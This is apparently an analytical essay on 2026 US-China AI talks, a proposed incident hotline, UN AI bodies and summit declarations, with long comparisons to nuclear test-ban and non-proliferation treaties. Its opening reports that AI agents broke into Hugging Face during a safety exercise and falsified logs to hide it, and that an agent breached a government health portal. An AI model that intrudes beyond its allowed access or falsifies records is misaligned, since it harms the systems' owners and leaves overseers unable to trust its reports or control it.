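Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, VOA reported. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, such incidents were on the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

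An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory might damage a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. This danger threatens both countries equally, whichever is ahead in AI, and they can worry about it without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

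A hotline helped with a similar problem in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the planes were going to bomb Egypt.

A message can reassure a rival only if a guilty government would be less likely to send it than an innocent one. Suppose that hackers shut down a Chinese hospital network, the trail leads to American servers, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington says it was an accident, they learn nothing, since an attacker would say the same. But if an innocent government would report the accident within an hour 80 percent of the time, and an attacker would do so only 20 percent of the time because an early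 warning would help the victim, then a report within the hour should lower the officials' estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 50 percent to 20 percent.

With the same numbers, an hour of silence raises it to 80 percent. So a channel could make things worse for a government that stays silent because it has no information. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant whom VOA interviewed, thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to pass on.

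The two governments already disagree somewhat about who should be responsible. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models well enough. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months").

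### The September texts

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session of the new dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Xi's state visit ended two days later, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, sets the two texts side by side.

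| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts differ mainly in the name they use for AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference could matter if the two governments ever write a rule for superintelligence in the older sense of AI far more capable than people, because they would need a word for it.

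The larger problem is that both texts leave out how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

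Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the same gaps. In October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, citing people close to the talks, said the two sides might work on a common scale for grading risks and set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* ("China and the US to hold AI dialogue in November; state-affiliated media outlet suggests three directions") lists a third item, giving more countries a voice in the discussion. The US government had not published an agenda by then.

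The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement involves senior leaders who meet often and can offer each other something in return, but it also ties a safety measure to negotiations over tariffs and soybeans. If the trade talks collapse, the officials responsible for warning each other about runaway AI will have stopped speaking.

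### Shenzhen and the chip rules

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese organisations had been renting computing power they couldn't buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026), but the meeting went ahead.

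The leaders then seem to have reached an agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

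China's published account is less specific. Xi said the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. Bessent may have accurately described a private understanding, or he may have taken a general remark about human control as a promise about weapons.

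In one sentence he called for human involvement in "any military decisions", and in another only in "major" ones. The Czech report asks whether it would be enough for a commander to approve an operation as a whole, or whether he would have to confirm each strike. In an operation with 500 strikes, approving the whole would require one signature, while confirming each strike would take more than eight hours at one minute per strike. An army that wants AI in order to act faster than its enemy would find the first requirement easy to accept and the second very hard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI for this speed, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

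The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the Lima pledge, but its status is much weaker. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He gave no details or dates. This was still a change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. But he still rejected wider rules, and in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

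The chip rules, which only one side had chosen, were the most concrete measure of that week. They are written down, a government department can enforce them, and they change what Chinese companies can do. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition. That separation may have made the understanding possible, but it also means that neither government had to give up any part of its AI programme to reach it.

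### Is the dialogue working?

The two governments have held at least one session of the dialogue. Officials set the next session for 27 November and were still settling its agenda and participants that month, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way"). Bessent wanted the talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. Exchanging test methods could help each government judge the danger from its own companies' models.

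The channel is harder to judge. As late as 10 November, Bessent described it in a speech as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Outsiders may not learn when it starts working, since governments seldom announce what they say on a hotline.

A working line may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers. China declined, although the two countries had had a defence telephone link since 2008. In September 2026 they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the balloon incident is a reason to expect that Beijing may use silence to show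 displeasure.

Trump and Xi were scheduled to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The news beforehand was mostly about trade. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit") reported that Washington had warned American companies about new Chinese regulations, that Beijing had accused Washington of double standards, and that their trade truce was to end on 10 January 2027.

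### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the research each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a summary by its chairs, and participants do not negotiate binding rules.

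No country blocked this, but the consensus had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than 70 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China supports both bodies. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance and said in the same answer that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

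The American objection is odd in one respect, because the panel has no power to dictate anything. The Assembly told it to avoid recommending particular policies and to leave out military uses. The panel could offer an account of the risks that is independent of both rivals, and a government that doubts the danger might believe this more readily than a warning from its rival. But that depends on officials in Washington and Beijing reading the panel's work, which the American government has rejected in advance. Excluding military uses also makes the panel less useful, since fear of losing a war is a large part of why a country races to develop AI.

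### Signatures at the summits

Governments have also met outside the UN, at general AI summits and at separate meetings on the responsible military use of AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. All these meetings produced texts, none of which is binding.

| Meeting | Who endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
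| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |

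At a general summit on AI at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China agreed that the most capable AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A little over two years later, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits rather than about its dangers. It had three times as many signatories, which illustrates how a declaration can gain support by requiring less.

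The AI summits changed some behaviour early on. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and the British one still tests models before their release. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. At least a dozen companies had such policies by the end of 2025. Some of the most important companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit can be credited with only some of the others.

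The meetings on military AI have lost support. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries went ahead. That would explain why the United States and China both stayed out, but the same dilemma existed in 2023, when both signed. The 2023 text was vaguer, and a different administration was in office in Washington.

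China did not endorse the Seoul military text of September 2024, which stressed the importance of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. More encouragingly, Xi accepted much the same principle in Lima two months later, when diplomats had already worked out how to word it. He may have been willing to accept it from an equal but not from a gathering of 60 countries, many of them American allies, or China may have objected to something else in the long Seoul document.

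### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have gone on much longer. Members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing them in Geneva in 2014. They adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019 and have since worked on what a further agreement might contain. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which argues that existing law is enough, can block a treaty alone. The mandate of the expert group holding the talks ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by that year.

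Frustrated governments took the subject to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | United States for, Russia against, China abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | United States for, Russia against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States and Russia against, China abstained |

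These resolutions called for reports, consultations and faster talks, and did not restrict any weapon. The United States changed its vote after Trump took office, though the resolutions had not become much more demanding. This suggests that UN votes reflect a government's opinion of the UN more than its plans for drones.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit very little, although its position sounds closer to a ban than America's. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and listed five features: they are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals want a weapon with all these features. The ban would not cover a drone that hunts people by itself but can be switched off.

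### The two tracks by the same tests

| | Who joined | What they promised | Written? | Can anyone check? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | United States, China | Humans decide on nuclear use | Yes, in both accounts | No | Nothing visible |
| September dialogue and channel | United States, China | To discuss risks and communicate about incidents | Yes, in separate texts | Meetings yes, withheld incidents no | Officials resumed talks |
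| Shenzhen, 2026 | United States, China | A human in major military operations | No | No | Nothing visible |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all; the United States opposed the panel | A yearly review of research and a yearly meeting | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell |
| General AI summits | From 28 to more than 80 countries | Broad principles | Yes | Only what companies publish | Some testing and company policies |
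| Military AI meetings | From about 60 countries down to 35 | Responsible use | Yes | No | Nothing visible |
| UN action on autonomous weapons | Most countries, without Russia or, since 2025, the United States | To keep talking | Yes | Yes | No restriction by a great power |

The US–China talks do well on participation but badly on nearly everything else. The UN process has better records and fairer membership, but its promises are so general that a government can keep them without changing its plans. In the earlier formula, ambition is close to zero for both, so their difference in membership hardly matters yet.

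The rivals seem to prefer dealing with each other rather than working through the UN. The United States voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, and less than a year later Trump reportedly agreed with Xi that humans must be involved in major military operations. This supports the first view's claim that great powers will accept limits negotiated with a rival that they would refuse in an agreement open to all countries. But the evidence is weak, because the Shenzhen understanding is unwritten and vague. A government that wanted to avoid any real constraint might also prefer such an understanding to a UN text that other countries could cite against it.

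### Optimists, sceptics and the next year

The optimists think the rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, who takes part in an unofficial dialogue on military AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years, said the dialogue was based on mutual interest. Xiao, of Tsinghua, also wants practical cooperation alongside competition. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. This hope is reasonable, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit missiles, though many other events in those years may also have contributed to the limits.

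Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, thinks American confidence helps, because a president who believes his country is ahead feels free to talk. That is plausible, but it also means a strong new Chinese model could end the talks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, define thresholds and act on what the leaders decide.

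More meetings would not settle this disagreement, because both sides expect them. By the end of 2027, the following would favour the optimists:

- Washington and Beijing publish the same definition of a reportable incident and name the offices that handle it.
- Both countries legally require AI companies to report such incidents quickly.
- One government warns the other about an accident before the victim or the press discovers it.
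- Both put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, with some account of what counts as "major" and as human involvement.
- The dialogue keeps meeting through a serious quarrel, for instance if the trade truce lapses in January.

The third of these would be the strongest, because a government that admits its own company's mistake gives a rival something to use against it. The sceptics' case would be supported if another agent crossed a border and the other country learned about it from a newspaper, if either side cancelled sessions to protest against chip rules or arms sales to Taiwan, or if the promised guardrails only repeated what the leaders had already said. A year in which nobody used the channel would prove little, because there might have been no accidents or companies might have hidden them.

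The UN process needs different tests. Supporters could claim progress if American and Chinese officials began citing the scientific panel's findings when setting their own safety rules, even if Washington kept voting against the panel. A mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons would matter more if at least one of the United States, Russia and China accepted it and the draft covered weapons their armies were buying. If the next resolution passes with 160 votes and the same countries again withhold support, it will only confirm the undisputed fact that most governments want a rule.

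## Can a great-power deal become a rule for everyone?

The United States and China could negotiate an AI agreement between themselves and then invite other countries to join. Two nuclear treaties of the 1960s began similarly, as drafts by a few governments that already had nuclear weapons. Most countries later joined both, so the treaties offer some evidence on whether a deal that suits rivals can also satisfy people who want all states to make the rules.

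### Three governments ban the visible tests

In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew. Public anger grew, and in October 1958 the three governments began talks on banning all tests.

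The test-ban talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It usually asked for 20 visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three at most. Kennedy later considered accepting five or six, which would have left the two sides only a few visits apart.

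In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, he compared American assurances that inspectors wouldn't spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman blame the same fear for other failed talks. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, cabled home that there was "obviously no use arguing", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He and his British colleague settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, where governments could detect them without on-site inspections. The three delegations finished the text in ten days.

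The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened their test ban treaty to every state. Because they disagreed about which governments were legitimate, each kept an official copy, so East Germany could sign in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington. By 2003 the treaty had 124 members, all with the same duty not to test above ground. However, the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963, Centre for International Law text) gives the three founders an important extra power, since no amendment can pass without all of their votes.

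Article I of the Partial Test Ban Treaty left room for a later ban on all tests (FCDO, 1964). In 1991 other members called a conference to extend the ban to underground tests. Seventy-four countries voted to keep working on the idea, but the United States and Britain voted against it, and either could have blocked the amendment alone.

France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China called it a fraud, proposed a world conference to destroy all nuclear weapons, and exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the signing. China had some reason to be suspicious. Kennedy's advisers hoped the ban would isolate China, and Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not pursue the idea. France and China together carried out more than 60 further tests in the atmosphere, the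 last in 1980.

The treaty's main success was in public health. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American estimate that fallout from 1950s nuclear tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. People in countries without nuclear weapons had been exposed to the same fallout, so they benefited from the ban whether or not their governments had helped write it.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty did much less to slow the arms race. To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Kimball and Boese add that once the most visible tests had stopped, the public put less pressure on governments to ban the rest. Negotiators didn't finish a complete ban until 1996.

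It is hard to know whether holding out for a comprehensive test ban in 1963 would have produced one sooner, though five years of argument over inspectors suggest it would not have. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up only the tests they could replace with underground ones, and this cut the fallout that had made other people care about testing.

### What the others got from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

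In August 1962 Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told the Soviet ambassador that their countries would both be better off if nobody else developed nuclear weapons. Moscow worried most about West Germany, and Washington about China. Five years later the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts would have forbidden all other members to acquire nuclear weapons, with no time limit, but would not have required the superpowers to disarm.

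*Is the NPT unraveling*, a study of speeches at the treaty's review conferences, explains that this could not last because few people at the time expected the other countries to renounce the bomb indefinitely while five states kept it. Over the next ten months the other countries, led on several points by Mexico, Sweden and Italy, won three main changes.

Drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognised a right to use peaceful nuclear technology, and the final treaty added a promise to share equipment and knowledge, with particular attention to developing countries. President Johnson offered to let international inspectors into American civilian nuclear plants because West Germany and others complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage.

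The drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as a hope. Mexico proposed making it a duty, which led to Article VI. That article commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The superpowers refused to name specific steps or dates.

Italy and others also objected to a permanent treaty. Under the final text, members would review it every five years, and after 25 years a majority would decide how long to extend it. That vote gave the countries without the bomb something to bargain with. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a promise to complete a test ban by 1996 and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Diplomats finished the test ban on time, but it never came into force, and the Middle East zone still does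 not exist. Because the extension was indefinite, the countries without the bomb had no later vote to bargain with when governments failed to keep their promises.

### Did the treaty stop countries from getting the bomb?

In 1963 Kennedy feared that by the 1970s there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. There are now nine. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the American research institute CSIS, notes that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

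These facts are weaker evidence than they look, because countries that did not want the bomb had little reason not to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this selection effect in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to bind itself, then compared members with outsiders that had been about as likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held across several versions of the analysis. This may be because inspections make cheating riskier and joining strengthens domestic opponents of a bomb.

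CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can show if the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Thirteen quantitative studies had reached differing results. So few countries have ever sought the bomb that a few judgments about which ones did can change the answer. For example, if 2 of 20 members and 6 of 20 similar non-members sought it, the treaty would seem to cut the rate by two-thirds. If historians then found a secret programme in one more member and decided that two of the non-members were never serious, the count would be 3 against 4, and the apparent reduction would shrink to a quarter.

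American alliances also kept several countries that could have built a bomb from wanting one. Still, Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is better evidence than a simple comparison of the treaty's members with non-members. The treaty probably helped, though nobody can say with confidence how much. So an unequal agreement that two rivals drafted for their own reasons seems to have made the world safer, after other countries changed its terms.

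### The complaint about Article VI, and the failure of 2026

Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that they kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers did not. The nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's warheads from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure from the research institute SIPRI cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow, and some arsenals are growing again. Article VI calls for negotiations, but there have been no talks on a replacement for New START since it expired.

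Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Kimball, 2026) describes how they failed to agree on a text. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members.

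The 2015 and 2022 reviews had also failed, and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three had failed in a row. Observers disagree about what went wrong. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that each conference deadlocked over one regional issue (the Middle East, Ukraine, then Iran), and that such issues should not be the focus of a review. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for keeping meaningful new disarmament steps out of the draft.

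Both explanations can be right. Iran and the United States prevented agreement on the text, but by then the text would have committed the nuclear powers to very little. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful technology.

The treaty remains in force, and its members will not review it again until 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that if they did not keep their promises, they should not assume other countries would keep theirs. Her warning was a prediction that the treaty would become less effective, as well as a complaint about fairness. The prediction has not come true widely so far, since no member has followed North Korea in leaving, but a country considering the bomb now has one more argument for building it.

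### Weaker terms or missing powers

According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of the conference's outcome document mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START. By the fourth draft, all three were gone. So was a reference to human control over nuclear weapons, even though Biden and Xi had endorsed that principle in Lima eighteen months earlier.

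The case for such concessions is that a weak text that the great powers accept can still do some good, and governments can strengthen it later. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth draft, so weakening the text may have brought in one great power. That draft also included more than the first about crisis communications and contacts between armed forces, which the rivals might have used.

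An advocate who opposes weakening the terms can answer that each concession becomes the standard for the next negotiation. In 2026 the supporters of disarmament made concessions but got no agreement, because Iran's objection was unrelated to the passages they had given up. They would have done better to offer their concessions as a package that lapsed if the conference failed.

Weak terms are easier to defend when a treaty has a good procedure for strengthening them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. The test ban treaty gave each founder a veto over amendments, and its members never managed to broaden the ban.

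### An unequal deal that does some good

In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, to allow sales of civilian nuclear technology to India. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group decides by consensus, so Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, all strong supporters of disarmament, could each have blocked the request. They held out for several weeks and agreed after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

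They had good reasons to agree. India was going to keep its weapons anyway, and under the deal it would open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors. Refusing would have avoided making an exception to the rule, but it would have left those reactors uninspected.

But by waiting, India obtained much of what other countries had given up the bomb to get. A government thinking about leaving the treaty, or staying out of a future one on AI, may conclude that it could also gain by waiting. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since the exemption, but it had already stopped testing in 1998, so the exemption deserves little credit.

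Advocates can accept an unequal deal without calling it fair. Governments can vote for the inspections, say publicly that the inequality is temporary, and name the conditions for ending it. The great powers give up little under this approach, and it keeps the exception from becoming a principle. It fails when the inequality is the purpose of the deal, as when the two countries that lead in a technology agree only on how to keep others from catching up.

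### Human rights and safety agreements

A milder and more common version of Thomson's question about working with an accused war criminal is whether to stop criticising a government to get it to sign an agreement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued in his 1975 Nobel lecture that disarmament and human rights depend on each other. A government that jails its critics is harder to trust, because nobody inside the country can report that it is cheating. This argument is practical as well as moral, since whistleblower programmes and interviews, two of the verification methods closest to ready for AI, depend on people who can speak safely.

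On the other hand, people killed in a nuclear war lose all their other rights too, and pressing a rival over human rights can ruin a deal without helping anyone. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement, and Jewish emigration, which was already falling, fell further.

Ronald Reagan avoided much of this problem by raising the cases of individual dissidents with Mikhail Gorbachev while their officials negotiated over missiles, without making the missile treaty depend on his response. Sakharov came home from internal exile in December 1986, a year before the two leaders signed. Gorbachev had his own reasons for releasing him, so this doesn't prove that American pressure worked, but it suggests that countries can still press each other on human rights when a treaty leaves them out.

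Some agreements would do active harm, though, and silence about those is much harder to justify. For example, if governments use surveillance to enforce a ban on dangerous AI research, an autocracy could also use that surveillance against dissidents. Advocates could reasonably refuse to support an agreement that gives governments such powers without limits on their use.

### Small forums and the universal one

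Diplomats' time is limited, especially in small countries, so a minister who attends a meeting of 30 like-minded governments may send a junior official to the UN. If the great powers can get what they want in a small forum, they have even less reason to put up with a large one. An advocate of large forums might therefore boycott small ones on principle.

The best argument for small forums is that they can prepare work that a universal one is too divided to begin. After holding meetings on military AI, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2024, which passed by a large majority. The meetings seem to have contributed to the UN process, but they later lost support, which suggests that neither the meetings nor the UN process had changed what the great powers wanted.

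Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) makes a similar case for the smallest nuclear forum, the regular talks among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These talks have stalled in recent years. If the five revived them and agreed on modest steps, such as better crisis communication, they would show the treaty's other members that they still valued it. The five could also use the talks to agree on what to refuse everyone else, so the other members would need to know what they discussed.

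The US–China dialogue on AI poses the same problem. Supporters of the UN process have little to gain from opposing the dialogue, because they can't stop it and it might prevent an accident. They can ask the two governments for reports from the talks and for any definition of a serious AI incident they agree on.

### What middle powers can do

In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old rules-based order was not coming back. He conceded that the strongest countries had always exempted themselves from its rules when it suited them. He argued that middle powers should combine, because one that negotiates alone with a great power does so from weakness. He favoured "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, each made up of countries that share enough values and interests to act together. He wanted democracies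 to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

Carney's approach partly retreats from the second view, since no single coalition would include everyone. He could reply that universal institutions were failing anyway. But a coalition of the willing leaves out those who refuse to join, and they may be the source of the danger. Canada, Japan and Germany could agree on excellent rules for superintelligence without affecting the companies most likely to build it.

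Latin America offers an encouraging precedent. In 1967, while the superpowers were still drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mexico led its neighbours in agreeing a treaty that declared their region free of nuclear weapons. All five recognised nuclear powers later promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against that treaty's members. Other regions have since created similar zones. But Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, a study of the 109 states eligible to join such zones, found that countries with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. The zones therefore attract the countries that need them least, although countries that expected conflict with a nuclear power were also more likely to ratify.

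Some middle powers have more influence over AI than they ever had over nuclear weapons, because they make things that both rivals need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory used with those chips, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals. If any of these countries stopped exporting, the supply of new chips would eventually fall everywhere.

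The earlier game of racing and restraint, a prisoner's dilemma, gives a rough idea of how much pressure middle powers would need to apply. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when one government races and 30 percent when both do, racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If middle powers could impose a penalty of slightly more than 1 on any government that raced, each rival would do better to hold back whatever the other did. That is a large penalty, about a third of the value of mutual restraint.

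"How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence" (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a coalition of middle powers that would ban superintelligence at home and use trade restrictions to press other countries, including the superpowers, to join. The pressure would increase as the coalition grew.

A sole supplier can cut off exports without a coalition, but it needs one to withstand the consequences. The Netherlands would face American or Chinese retaliation alone, whereas ten countries could share the losses and retaliate together. Most of these countries also depend on the United States for their defence. So far the Netherlands has used its position mainly to restrict sales to China, under American pressure, which helps one rival against the other rather than restraining both.

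Belfield suggests a less confrontational course, in which the United States and its allies would build the most advanced AI together through a public–private partnership. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a single state or a few large companies. Allies would gain access to advanced chips and some say in the project, but they would be junior partners on one side of the rivalry. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of his plan.

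Middle powers probably have their greatest influence over the terms of a deal that the great powers already want. Mexico, Sweden and Italy did not start the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could not have forced one on the superpowers. But once Washington and Moscow wanted other countries to sign, those countries could demand concessions in return.

### Terms that outsiders could accept

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, they would soon want other governments to accept the same limits, because chips, models and researchers cross borders. Five terms would make the agreement easier for those governments to accept, and the two nuclear treaties had some of these terms.

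| Term | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | A possible US–China agreement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
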